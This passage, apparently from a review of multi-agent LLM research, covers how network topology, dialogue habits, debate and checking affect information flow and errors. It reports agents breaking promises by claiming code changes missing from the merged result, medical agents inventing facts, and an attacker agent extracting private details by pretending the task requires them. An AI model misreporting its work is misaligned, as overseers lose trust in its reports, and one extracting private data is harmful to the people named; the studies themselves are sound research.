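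The table shows tracer durability as a percentage.

| Topology | GPT 4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 76 | 84 | 97 | 48 |
| Tree | 77 | 76 | 91 | 49 |
| Merging branches | 49 | 64 | 82 | 21 |
| All-to-all | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Custom | 96 | 96 | 99 | 90 |

Graphs with merging branches did worst with every model. To check whether this was only because those graphs were longer, Mazumder and colleagues looked at single hops. Among arrows whose sender had written the tag, they counted how often the receiver left it out.

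| Model | Loss per hop in chains | Loss per hop in merging graphs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 mini | 16% | 33% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8% | 27% | 3.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 3% | 16% | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 65% | 1.6 |

The 95% in the invented example was therefore optimistic for most of these models. At its measured rate, GPT 4.1 mini would get a tag through a four-hop chain about 50% of the time, or about 40% if the last hop lost tags at the rate measured for merging graphs. For Qwen, the figures are 89% and 77%. The rates for merging graphs are rough because they are based on only 37 to 64 arrows per model.

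Across the four models, the tag did not reach the end of 90 runs with merging branches. The run records show that in 47 of them, the agent at the merge point received the tag but left it out. In another 21, an agent after the merge dropped it. In the remaining 22, the tag never reached the merge point, and in all but one of those the first agent had not written it in any message. Those failures are weak evidence about the effect of merging, because the first agent would probably have left the tag out in a chain too.

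In one of the 47 cases, an agent received three messages about a data pipeline. One of them required the company to keep raw data for 97 days and to disguise personal details. The agent wrote a plan that covered data collection, cloud servers and processor use but mentioned neither requirement. The plan contained no errors, and a reader who had not seen the messages would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

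Some of the 47 agents may have kept the requirement and dropped only its tag. Mazumder and colleagues checked for paraphrases by looking for words from the tag in the output, and found none. But this check could miss an instruction to "keep the raw files for 97 days", which shares no whole word with the tag in this example, DATA-POLICY-RTN97DAYS-PII500MS.

The evidence against merging is also weaker for GPT 4.1 mini alone than the table suggests. The difference between its 76% in chains and 49% in merging graphs just misses statistical significance (p = 0.058 after correction for multiple comparisons). The order is the same in all four models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they all attempted the same tasks, so quirks of those tasks could have produced the shared order.

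### Why this supports "comparable to" and not "more than"

Topology accounts for 7% of the variance in tag survival with Qwen, 15% with Gemini, 23% with GPT 4.1 mini and 40% with Llama. Mazumder and colleagues base their claim that structure matters about as much as the model on these figures. The averages and spreads they publish for the four models imply that model choice accounts for about 9%, but this calculation differs from theirs, so the comparison is only approximate. Taken at face value, these figures would even support a claim that topology matters more than model choice.

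However, much of the topology effect comes from the all-to-all and custom graphs, where agents hardly have to relay the tag. Llama lost the tag on 40% of hops in a chain but scored 100% in the all-to-all network. It scored higher there because every agent reads the source directly and only one output at the deepest layer has to contain the tag, not because it preserved the tag more reliably.

Without those two topologies, switching among chains, trees and merging branches changes survival by 16 to 29 points, depending on the model. Switching model changes it by 42 to 61 points, depending on the topology, but most of that is due to Llama, by far the weakest of the four models. Without Llama, switching model changes survival by 15 to 32 points, about as much as switching topology. "Comparable" is therefore a fair description of the two effects, and the larger gaps in either direction come from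 one very weak model or two very easy topologies.

The drop in survival may come partly from the tasks, not just the graph, because each task was written for one particular topology. A code review that passes from one agent to the next suits a chain, while a plan that has to reconcile the demands of several departments suits merging branches. The second kind of task probably contains more competing requirements, and an agent might drop some of them even if it received everything in a single message.

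Mazumder and colleagues chose this design because, they argue, moving a task to a topology nobody would use for it creates failures of its own. They also balanced the topologies by subject and difficulty, and the results barely changed when they drew equal numbers of tasks from each. But tasks of similar difficulty can still differ in content. A cleaner test would run each task under several plausible topologies, with the same facts given to the same agents.

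One of their smaller experiments gives better evidence that connections themselves matter, though only for one weak model, Llama. They deliberately increased how isolated the agents were from each other, running 50 tasks at each of three levels. As isolation increased, tag survival fell from 73% to 61% and then to 36%.

### Reaching agreement in larger groups

In AgentCollabBench, a fact mostly has to get from one place to another. Groups also have to agree on things, and for that information has to flow in several directions at once. Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, gave groups of agents five classic problems from distributed computing:

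- *Colouring*: each agent joins a group, and no two neighbours may join the same one.
- *Matching*: agents pair up with neighbours until no two unpaired neighbours are left.
- *Vertex cover*: some agents become coordinators, so that every link has a coordinator on at least one end and no coordinator is unnecessary.
- *Leader election*: exactly one agent declares itself the leader.
- *Consensus*: all agents choose the same value, 0 or 1.

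An agent has the names of its neighbours and the size of the group, but no information about the rest of the graph. In each round, it reads its neighbours' latest messages and replies to each one separately. After a fixed number of rounds, every agent gives its answer, and the group passes only if all the answers fit together. For the last two problems, the number of rounds is 2D + 1, which is enough for a message to cross the network and a reply to come back. D is the diameter of the graph, the number of links between the two agents furthest apart.

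The average score depended heavily on the model, ranging from 26% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 27 graphs of 4 to 16 agents. Consensus was the easiest problem for most models, with scores from 67% to 100%. Larger groups did much worse. Grötschla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with up to 100 agents, and almost every 100-agent group failed on all five problems.

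The conversations explain some of the failures. Some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In others, agents followed a strategy without telling their neighbours. Agents also generally believed what their neighbours told them, including false claims about the shape of the network.

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, reused these five problems in MAFBench, a suite that compares nine frameworks (software packages for building multi-agent systems). Most of its tests hold the model fixed. The frameworks don't support several rounds of messages between agents over an arbitrary graph, so the topology test uses networks that the suite builds. Its results therefore don't show that one framework coordinates better than another.

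They report that, in large groups, coordination success ranges from above 90% to below 30% depending on topology. Only the all-to-all network consistently reached consensus. With 100 agents, it needed three rounds and used 2.6 million tokens. A "small-world" graph of the same size, in which most links are local and a few are shortcuts, used 10.7 million. The all-to-all network has far more links, but it used fewer tokens because the conversation was much shorter.

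On the matching task with 50 agents, the all-to-all network scored 24%, while a "scale-free" graph, in which a few agents have many links and many have few, scored 68%. A plausible reason is that an agent needs to know what its neighbours are doing to find a partner, and in an all-to-all network it has 49 neighbours all making offers at once. Orogat and colleagues conclude that the right topology depends on whether a task needs local or global information, which is a more useful result than the headline range.

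Several features of the test make the range hard to interpret. It seems to cover different problems as well as different topologies, since scores above 90% in large groups are common for colouring, while the 24% is for matching. In matching, all-to-all groups had eight rounds with up to 16 agents but only three with 50 or 100, because the diameter of an all-to-all network is always 1. Scale-free groups of 50 had eleven rounds. Some of the drop to 24% could come from having fewer rounds to negotiate. Each configuration also ran only once.

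The results on consensus also conflict with the earlier ones. Orogat and colleagues report that agents did not reliably reach consensus on any sparse graph, which they attribute to clusters that cannot merge. But in tests by Grötschla and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet always reached consensus on sparse graphs of up to 16 agents. Those tests had enough rounds for information to travel between any two agents, so sparse links alone can't explain the failures at small sizes. The model or the prompts must have contributed.

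Scores for colouring seem to conflict in the other direction, with 98% for 100 agents on a small-world graph in MAFBench and almost zero for 100 agents in the original benchmark. The likely reason is a difference in scoring. The original benchmark counts a colouring as a failure if any two neighbours choose the same colour, whereas MAFBench uses pass-or-fail scoring only for leader election and consensus. A group in which 98% of the choices are compatible could easily score zero in the original benchmark.

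With the graphs held fixed, changing the model moved scores by 54 points in the original benchmark. One of the study's design principles, that coordination "is governed by communication topology, not by agent intelligence", is therefore too strong. The study's title, which claims only that model intelligence is not the whole story, fits the evidence better.

### When the format loses the message

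Information can also get lost when a message has to follow a set format. Orogat and colleagues tested this with CrewAI, a framework that can ask a model for a plan before it starts work. The plan must follow a strict structure so that the program can read it. They compared these structured plans with plans in ordinary prose and with no plan, using ten models on school mathematics, common-sense questions and harder mathematics.

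The structured plan lowered accuracy by up to 32 points. Qwen-7B, a small model, fell from 70% to 38% on the common-sense questions, and on school mathematics 85% of its outputs broke the required structure. The program discarded plans it couldn't parse, even though they may have been good. Prose plans never failed in this way, and with them the same model scored 74% on the common-sense questions.

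Formatting explains only some of the losses. GPT-4.1 followed the structure every time and still fell from 86% to 60% on the harder mathematics, while a prose plan lowered its score by only two points. Something about writing or receiving the structured plan must have hurt its answers. The stronger models in the test, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, also followed the structure every time and lost at most three points, but they took 2.5 to 15 times as long as without a plan. The 32-point loss is therefore out of date for current frontier models, though planning still slows them down. The finding also comes from only one framework, because none of the other eight offers this kind of planning step.

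Orogat and colleagues also found that Concordia, a framework for social simulations, took about 60 times as long as a direct call to the model to answer "What is 2+2?". Concordia is a hub because it routes everything the agents do through a "game master". But a stripped-down hub that they built added only about 14 milliseconds of its own, so the delay comes from how Concordia works rather than from having a hub.

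### What else travels over dense links

Early research on topologies was mostly about performance. Grötschla and colleagues cite MacNet, a 2024 system by Qian and colleagues that connects agents in fixed graphs, as evidence that networks of agents can outperform a single agent. MultiAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark of 550 tasks, also varies the topology and scores groups by the milestones they reach. According to a benchmark comparison by Mazumder and colleagues, MultiAgentBench doesn't plant facts or errors in the group, so it isn't designed to track a particular piece of information through the network.

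*Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises two other studies from 2024 on what happens when an agent is faulty or hostile. NetSafe found that densely linked groups were easier to disrupt, and that agents were safer the further they were from the attacker. Huang and colleagues found that hierarchies can be more resilient to faulty agents than flat or fully connected teams. A hierarchy has fewer routes for a bad message, and an agent higher up may catch the mistake.

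AgentCollabBench makes it possible to compare good and bad information in the same topologies. The table averages the percentages for its four models.

| Topology | Tag survives | False statement accepted | Private tag leaks into next task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 76 | 29 | 0.1 |
| Tree | 73 | 23 | 8.6 |
| Merging branches | 54 | 16 | 3.8 |
| All-to-all | 100 | 32 | 1.4 |
| Custom | 95 | 26 | 6.0 |

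The all-to-all network preserved the most tags and also spread the most falsehoods. Merging branches did the opposite on both. An agent at a merge point seems to drop information that arrives from only one side, whether or not it is true. This filter is useful against an error made by one agent, but harmful when only one agent knows about a safety rule. The differences in the second column are less reliable than those in the first, since topology had a statistically significant effect on false beliefs only with Llama. (Llama was also the exception to the pattern, because it accepted the most falsehoods in chains.)

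Leakage between tasks was highest in trees and close to zero in chains. The all-to-all network leaked less than the merging branches did, so leakage doesn't track the density of links. It may depend more on what an agent keeps in memory when a new task begins than on which agents it can talk to.

The number of links does seem to affect a different problem, the leakage of private information between agents. Liu and colleagues gave one agent a document with invented personal details, such as an adoption certificate with a child's name and date of birth. The group then worked on a harmless question, such as why adoption certificates carry a unique identifier. Another agent, the attacker, asked for the personal details as though the task required them. The groups had four to six agents and talked for up to ten rounds, and the score was the share of the details that appeared in the attacker's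 final message.

With Llama 3.1 70B and six agents, the attacker recovered 25% of the details in an all-to-all network and 13% in a chain. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a similar pattern, with 19% and 11%. Some of these differences could be noise. All pairs of agents in an all-to-all network are in equivalent positions, yet three pairs leaked 22%, 26% and 28% in the Llama runs. The 12-point gap between the all-to-all network and the chain in the Llama runs is about twice that 6-point spread.

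Distance had a stronger effect than the overall shape of the network. When the agent with the document sat at one end of a six-agent chain, the attacker's share depended on how many links away it was:

| Links between document and attacker | Details recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8 |
| 2 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1.3 |

Each extra link roughly halved the leakage. The tags in AgentCollabBench survived much better in most models, probably because the agents were supposed to pass them on. Here the agents in between had no reason to repeat details such as a child's date of birth. Most leaks happened in the first two or three rounds, so ending a conversation early would not have prevented many of them. Times and places leaked much more often than names or official identification numbers.

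In Liu and colleagues' results, the choice of model seems to affect leakage more than topology does, although they call topology the dominant factor. In the all-to-all network with four agents, Llama leaked 30% of the details, six times as much as GPT-4o's 5%. Changing the topology at most halved Llama's leakage in groups of four or six. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini leaked so little that the ranking of the topologies was no longer stable. For example, in groups of six using GPT-4o mini, the tree leaked slightly more than the all-to-all network.

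A developer can vary the density of links within a system. If the last agent in a pipeline must obey a security rule, the agent that knows the rule can have a direct link to the last agent, even if everything else passes through a chain. The developer can also place an agent that needs a confidential file several links away from any agent that writes to outsiders. But links carry whatever the agents write, so a direct link meant to deliver the security rule will also carry the sending agent's mistakes unless the developer restricts what that agent may send over it.

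## How agents talk, question and agree

Linking two agents does not determine what they say to each other. They may ask for the facts they lack or guess them, and they may accept an answer because they checked it or because the other agents gave it.

### A maze divided between two agents

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much performance is lost through conversation with only two agents and one connection. In one task, each agent gets a copy of a maze with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together show every cell. The agents exchange messages until one sends an agreed closing marker or each has had 50 turns. A program then scores their route by dividing the number of valid moves before the first mistake by the length of the shortest route.

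The 32 tasks fall into three families. Spatial tasks are mostly mazes and routes. Relational tasks are questions about networks, such as who is whose ancestor when each agent is told half the parents in a family tree. Constraint tasks require an arrangement that obeys rules, such as a meeting schedule when each agent is told half the people's free hours.

The "tax" is the loss compared with a single agent that has all the information:

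tax = (score of one agent with the whole problem) − (score of two copies of the same model with half each)

Sun and colleagues ran each task 50 times with each of eleven models. They also gave a single agent both halves, still separate and partly hidden. The table shows average scores as percentages.

| Task family | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both halves | Two agents, one half each |
|---|---|---|---|
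| Spatial | 75 | 70 | 43 |
| Relational | 90 | 87 | 70 |
| Constraint | 87 | 84 | 74 |

The middle column is a useful control. Scores fall by only 3 to 5 points when a single agent has to merge the halves, but by another 10 to 27 when the halves are divided between two agents. The model and the information are the same in both cases, so most of the loss must come from the conversation. A shortage of compute probably doesn't explain it, because the single agent had only one answer and one chance to revise it, while the pairs had many turns.

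More capable models lost less when working in pairs. GPT-5 scored 99% alone and 93% in a pair, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs on the constraint tasks. Sun and colleagues meant every task to be easy for one agent, so that a low score in a pair would indicate poor coordination. The tasks were easy for GPT-5 but not for the weaker models. GPT-4o mini scored only 58% alone, so it is harder to tell whether poor coordination or task difficulty caused its losses in pairs.

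### Four stages at which pairs fail

To find out what went wrong, Sun and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failed runs, grouped the descriptions by similarity, and sorted the groups into four stages of a conversation:

- *Grounding*: every claim comes from something in one of the two halves. In a street-map task, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped the rows and columns of its own grid and reported walls in the wrong places. Its partner never challenged them.
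- *Querying*: at least one agent asks the other for a specific fact. In a logic puzzle, two GPT-4o mini agents took turns announcing clues and never asked for one. They filled in one of twelve cells correctly.
- *Integration*: before proposing an answer, an agent writes out the combined picture from both halves.
- *Re-derivation*: the agent that receives the proposed answer works through it again before the conversation ends.

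One maze run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro lasted four messages. The first agent described its map, proposed a move to the right and asked, "What do you see on your map?" The second replied only "Move right to (0,1)." The first agreed and asked what its partner saw after moving. The second then sent the closing marker. They had agreed on one step of the route and scored 8%. Neither agent had written down a joint map that they could recheck.

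Two-thirds of failed runs went wrong at two or more stages, and 13% went wrong at none. A language model labelled where each run went wrong. Four experts who labelled 100 of the runs mostly agreed with it on grounding, querying and integration, but less so on re-derivation.

Successful pairs did all four things more often, but that alone doesn't show that doing them causes success, since a stronger model may both talk better and solve more. Sun and colleagues therefore added four instructions to the prompt: cite the source of every figure, ask a specific question in the second message, write out the combined state before proposing an answer, and recompute the answer before ending. Together these closed 38% of the gap, with a margin of error of 14 points either way. They then removed one instruction at a time:

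| Instructions given | Share of the gap closed (%) |
|---|---|
| All four | 38 |
| Without grounding | 28 |
| Without querying | 18 |
| Without integration | 36 |
| Without re-derivation | 10 |

Rechecking the answer seems to matter most. Removing the integration instruction made almost no difference, even though integration had been the best single predictor of the loss. This may be because an agent retracing the whole route has to assemble the whole map anyway.

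The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. Sun and colleagues report an average rise of 7.9 points, but the rise was 3.7 points (from 40.2% to 43.9%) on the subset of 31 tasks they used to compare dialogue lengths. The instructions also led to conversations with slightly fewer turns but 43% more characters.

Raising the limit of 50 exchanges would probably not have helped, because only 4% of completed runs reached it. Those runs scored 24% on average, compared with 64% for runs that ended on their own, so the limit mostly stopped conversations that were already going badly.

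### Who speaks first, and when questions help

Sun and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 nano, a weak model, with three stronger ones and tried both speaking orders. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair scored 73% whichever agent started. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the pair scored one point higher when DeepSeek started, and with GPT-5, it scored five points higher when the weak model started. These results don't support a general rule about which agent should speak first.

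On these tasks, replacing one agent with a stronger model raised the score several times as much as improving the speaking order or instructions did. Two GPT-4.1 nano agents scored 35%, while one paired with a stronger model scored between 71% and 76%.

Puzzles with hidden halves are artificial, however. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent adds a different feature to its own copy of the same program. It can't see its partner's edits, but it can send a message at any time. Software then merges the changes and runs the tests for both features. The researchers wrote joint solutions to confirm that the features can coexist.

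Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. The pairs also had to merge their work, a difficulty that has little to do with conversation and that a single agent avoids by working in one copy.

Turning off messages between agents made no statistically significant difference to the success rate. When agents could send messages, they spent up to 20% of their steps on them, and with most models this reduced merge conflicts, where two sets of edits clash in the same lines. But agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, they kept out of each other's lines and still failed because they never discussed which parameter values to use.

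Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent ignored its partner's stated plan. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, for example by reporting a change that was missing from the merged code. In the other 26%, an agent failed to communicate, such as by not answering a direct question.

In a test of larger groups on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of the drop may come from having more features that must work at the same time. If each extra agent adds its own feature, independent failures alone would lower success to about 47% with four agents. The rest of the drop suggests that coordination also gets harder. These tasks were much easier than average, since pairs normally succeeded on only a quarter of tasks.

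CooperBench seems to contradict the advice to ask questions. Runs without merge conflicts had 2.04 planning messages for every question, while runs with conflicts had 1.31. Runs with a plan in the first turn had a conflict rate of 29%, compared with 52% for runs without one. Khatua and colleagues conclude that questions are a sign of trouble and don't fix it.

The two findings can both be right. In a split maze, an agent lacks facts that only its partner has, so asking is a natural way to get them. In CooperBench, both agents start with the same code and mainly lack each other's intentions, which a partner can announce without being asked. An unanswered question achieves nothing in either setting. The maze study provides somewhat stronger evidence about questions, because Sun and colleagues changed the instructions and observed the effect, while the CooperBench ratio only compares runs that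 went well with runs that went badly.

### Debate as an algorithm

Agents in a debate usually all receive the same question and the same information. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Each of N agents answers the question independently.
2. In each round, every agent reads the previous answers of the agents connected to it, including its own, and answers again.
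3. After T rounds, the most common answer wins.

With no rounds of talk (T = 0), this is just a majority vote, so if talking helps, scores must be higher with one or more rounds than with none.

Choi and colleagues tested this with five agents and two small open models on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. A single Qwen2.5-7B agent averaged 72.0%, and a vote without debate averaged 76.9%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0% and 72.4%. The table shows the scores after debate.

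| Who reads whom | Model | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | Qwen | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Sparse links | Qwen | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.6 |
| Central agent | Qwen | 65.5 | 66.1 | 66.7 |
| All-to-all | Llama | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Sparse links | Llama | 69.9 | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| Central agent | Llama | 60.9 | 60.5 | 56.7 |

Voting without debate scored higher on average than every version of debate, and extra rounds of debate usually lowered scores. Debate did win on some benchmarks, such as professional medicine questions, where Qwen scored between 81% and 82% after debate and 79% with a vote.

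Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of how an agent updates its beliefs. Suppose an agent keeps a tally with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then reads five answers and adds a point to its tally for each. If all the agents started with the same tally, on average three of the five answers are right and the new tally is 6 to 4, which is still 60%. The agent may happen to read four right answers, or only two, but these differences average out.

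In general, let p be the agent's current belief in the right answer, S the total points in its tally, n the number of answers it reads, and q the average belief of the agents that wrote them. Its expected belief after the round is

(S × p + n × q) / (S + n)

If q equals p, the result is p. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. Under these assumptions, debate raises or lowers individual agents' belief in the correct answer but leaves the expected share of correct belief unchanged.

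The same model can explain why debate scores lower than a vote. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority answer is right 68% of the time. If debate brings all five to the same answer, that answer is still right 60% of the time, and voting doesn't improve accuracy.

The result assumes that the agents whose messages an agent reads believe in the right answer, on average, as strongly as that agent does. It also assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them, and that a right answer carries no more weight than a wrong one. If right answers came with arguments that other agents could check, they would persuade more often, and average belief in the right answer would rise. The theorem also doesn't cover cases like the split maze, where a message can contain a fact that lets its reader work out something new.

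Choi and colleagues broke the balance by preventing agents from changing a correct answer. With Qwen, this raised the score of five rounds of all-to-all debate from 71% to 83%. The method requires knowing the answers in advance, so they also tried two rules that don't. Under one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the majority, and under the other, it adopts the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised the score to about 75%, which is still below that of a vote taken before the debate.

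Real debates can also do worse than the theorem predicts. In arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, but after three rounds of all-to-all debate the group was right only 67% of the time. Even if two of the five agents were right whenever the group was wrong, the agents' average accuracy after the debate was at most 80%. The average therefore probably fell, which would mean that some agents gave up correct answers.

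### When agents follow each other

In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) built a game to study when agents trust their own evidence and when they follow others. A program picks one of 28 national flags and shows each agent a different piece covering a sixteenth of the flag's area. A red and white piece, for example, might suggest Austria when the flag is Yemen's. In the pairwise version, the program repeatedly picks one agent to speak and another to listen. The speaker names a country and gives a reason, and the listener keeps its last eight messages. In the broadcast version, all agents see each other's current guesses.

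In one test, Pavlova and Tanaka filled an agent's memory with eight messages and varied how many named the wrong country. When the agent's own piece of evidence fitted only one country, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stuck with that country. Claude Haiku 4.5 switched to the wrong country more often as more messages named it. So how readily an agent gives up good evidence depends partly on the model. Pavlova and Tanaka also cite Wynn and colleagues (2025) and Yao and colleagues (2025) among studies in which discussion led agents from right answers to wrong ones or failed to beat a simple vote.

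Following others makes sense when an agent's own piece is ambiguous. In the broadcast version, prompts that told agents to rely more on each other raised average accuracy from 54% to 81%. In the pairwise version, these prompts helped only up to a point. An agent that hears from one speaker at a time may adopt a wrong answer before it hears a right one, so the same prompt can help or hurt depending on who reads whose messages.

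The game is better known for its result on group size. In the pairwise version with GPT-4o, average accuracy peaked at 16 agents and fell in larger groups. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in consensus or a split. The percentages are ranges because they depend on the cut-offs used to define each outcome. The remaining runs ended with more scattered answers.

| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split |
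|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53 | 26–34 | 13–24 |
| 16 | 50–53 | 0–11 | 18–45 |
| 64 | 37–42 | 0–5 | 34–55 |
| 128 | 38–41 | 0 | 57–60 |

Larger groups almost never agreed on a wrong answer, and instead split between the right country and a plausible rival. Correct agreement fell from about half of runs to 40%, but with about 40 runs per group size, that is a difference of only four or five runs and could be chance. The shift from wrong agreement to splits is much larger, so it is more convincing.

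Pavlova and Tanaka attribute the change to which pieces the group holds. In one of their calculations, a piece has a 29% chance of clearly indicating the right country and a 16% chance of clearly suggesting the rival. A group of four has a 25% chance of holding no piece that clearly indicates the right country, so it can easily settle on a wrong answer. A group of 16 almost always holds at least one such piece, but it also has a 94% chance of holding one that clearly suggests the rival. Agents with clear evidence for either country don't change their answers, and the undecided agents keep hearing both.

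This explains the splits better than it explains the peak at 16 agents. If undecided agents simply copy whoever they hear, the calculation predicts that accuracy keeps rising with group size. Pavlova and Tanaka got a peak only after adding a bias toward the right answer and averaging over the evidence in each run, and that peak came at 32 agents.

The timing of messages also affected accuracy. In one game with eight agents, only two had pieces that indicated the right country. Pavlova and Tanaka gave a clearly informative piece to each of the other six in turn, keeping the schedule of speakers and listeners the same. The group's accuracy rose by 13 to 75 points depending on which agent received the piece, and it rose most when that agent's messages could reach the rest soonest. Each of these figures comes from a single game.

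Under30CEO, a business site, presented the decline beyond about 16 agents as a lesson for companies that deploy teams of AI agents. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about deployed systems from the game. The number 16 probably depends on the flags, the size of the pieces and the eight-message memory.

### False consensus in medical systems

Medical multi-agent systems often imitate a case conference, with agents playing specialists who discuss a patient and give a joint answer. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined whether agreement in these systems comes from checking the evidence. They collected 3,600 logs from six systems and six sets of medical questions, some with images. They used 720 of these logs to develop a list of ten kinds of failure. Two clinical experts then independently labelled another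 360 logs and found no other kinds.

An auditor agent next looked for the ten failures in 14,400 runs without influencing them:

| Failure | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their initial views without re-examining the evidence | 98.4 |
| An agent in a specialist role doesn't use specialist knowledge | 42.7 |
| Authority of a role distorts the decision | 28.8 |
| An assigned role doesn't suit the clinical task | 22.7 |
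| Views contradict those from earlier rounds | 18.5 |
| An agent invents a fact or something in an image | 16.6 |
| Agents leave a conflict unresolved in the discussion | 9.3 |
| The final decision ignores contradictory reasoning | 5.5 |
| A wrong consensus overrides a correct minority | 5.1 |
| An agent neglects or misinterprets a type of input, such as an image | 4.6 |

In one case, an agent mistook a label in an image of a tissue specimen for a surgical clamp, and the later discussion reinforced the mistake. In other runs, the agents settled on one answer because several of them chose it, even though their reasons were incompatible.

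Three medical experts checked the auditor on 400 cases, half of which it had flagged. They rejected 48 of the 200 flags and found six failures among the 200 cases it had passed, so the common failures probably occur somewhat less often than the table shows. The rates near 5% could be too high or too low, because removing wrong flags would lower them but even a few missed failures per hundred cases would raise them substantially.

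Agents repeated themselves in 98.4% of cases, so repetition does little to distinguish the cases that end well from those that end badly. A more serious problem occurred in 5.1% of cases, where an agent already had the right answer and the group discarded it.

Deference to authority rose from 35% at the first attempt to combine the agents' views to 69% at the third. Selection may explain some of this increase, since cases that need a third attempt are likely to be harder or more disputed than those settled at the first.

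## How checking and voting keep errors from accumulating

The medical agents mostly agreed without re-examining the evidence, so their agreement removed few errors. How much a real check would help depends on how many parts a task has, how often each part is wrong and how many of the errors the check finds.

### The arithmetic of errors

Suppose a task has n parts, all of which must be right, and each part is wrong with probability p. If the errors are independent, all the parts are right with probability (1 − p)^n, so

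chance of failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If four agents each write one part of a server configuration and each has a 10% chance of error, the configuration fails 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). A checker that catches and repairs a share d of the errors lowers the error rate per part from p to p(1 − d). If d is 75%, the rate falls from 10% to 2.5%, and the configuration fails about 10% of the time (1 − 0.975⁴). The same checker is much less adequate for a longer task with 20 parts, where it lowers the failure rate from 88% to 40%.

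Checkers also raise false alarms. Suppose a checker rejects 30% of correct parts and 75% of wrong ones, and agents rewrite every rejected part. If 900 of 1,000 drafts are correct, 630 correct drafts and 25 wrong ones pass, so the agents need about six drafts to get four accepted parts. False alarms also make the accepted parts less reliable, because they remove only correct drafts. About 3.8% of accepted parts are wrong, and the whole fails 14% of the time.

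The damage is greater if the checker rewrites parts itself. If it breaks 5% of the correct parts and fixes 75% of the wrong ones, the error rate per part is 7% and the whole fails 25% of the time, which removes most of the benefit of checking.

Real errors are rarely independent. If four parts are each wrong in 10% of cases and any error makes the whole fail, the whole fails in 10% of cases when the errors always occur together and in 40% when no two ever coincide. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out value-added tax, reports that a formula assuming independence may overestimate failures because errors cluster on the same hard cases. It may also underestimate them because errors are spread across cases or arise when one agent hands work to another.

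### A theorem on error amplification

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, a preprint that compares agent systems with gene regulation in cells, turns this arithmetic into a theorem about topologies. The amplification factor A is the group's probability of failure divided by that of a single agent. For n agents working on separate subtasks, the theorem gives two upper limits:

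- independent agents: A ≤ n
- a hub that detects a share d of the errors: A ≤ n(1 − d)

The theorem assumes that the workers' errors are independent, that one surviving error spoils the result, and that the hub catches the same share d of errors in every subtask. The chance that at least one of n errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, np, and dividing by p gives a limit of n. With a hub, each error survives with probability p(1 − d), so the limit falls to n(1 − d).

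In Banu's example, three agents each write part of a software change, and each is wrong 10% of the time. Without review, the change fails 27.1% of the time, so A is 2.71. A reviewer that catches half the errors lowers the failure rate to 14.3% and A to 1.43. To lower the limit to 1, the hub must catch a fraction 1 − 1/n of the errors, or 75% with four workers and 90% with ten.

The theorem is correct but proves less than its name suggests. It assumes the detection rate, so it gives no reason to expect a hub to catch many errors. It also compares the group with a single agent that does only one subtask. If that agent did all n subtasks with the same error rate, it would fail exactly as often as the unchecked group. In this model, the amplification comes from the number of subtasks, not from dividing them among several agents.

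The limit of n also can't be compared with the factor of 17.2 that Kim, Gu and colleagues reported for small groups of independent agents, because that factor is a trace measure, not a ratio of failure probabilities. Banu makes a similar point and treats the reported factors as evidence only for how the two topologies rank.

### A million moves without an error

At a 1% error rate per step, a run of 1,000 unchecked steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested whether correcting errors at every step could make a far longer run succeed. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2^D − 1 moves,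 which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post by the company whose laboratory led the work, earlier tests found that reasoning models working alone failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves. MAKER instead uses a separate agent for each move:

1. A program gives an agent the rule for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
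2. The agent returns one move and the position that results from it.
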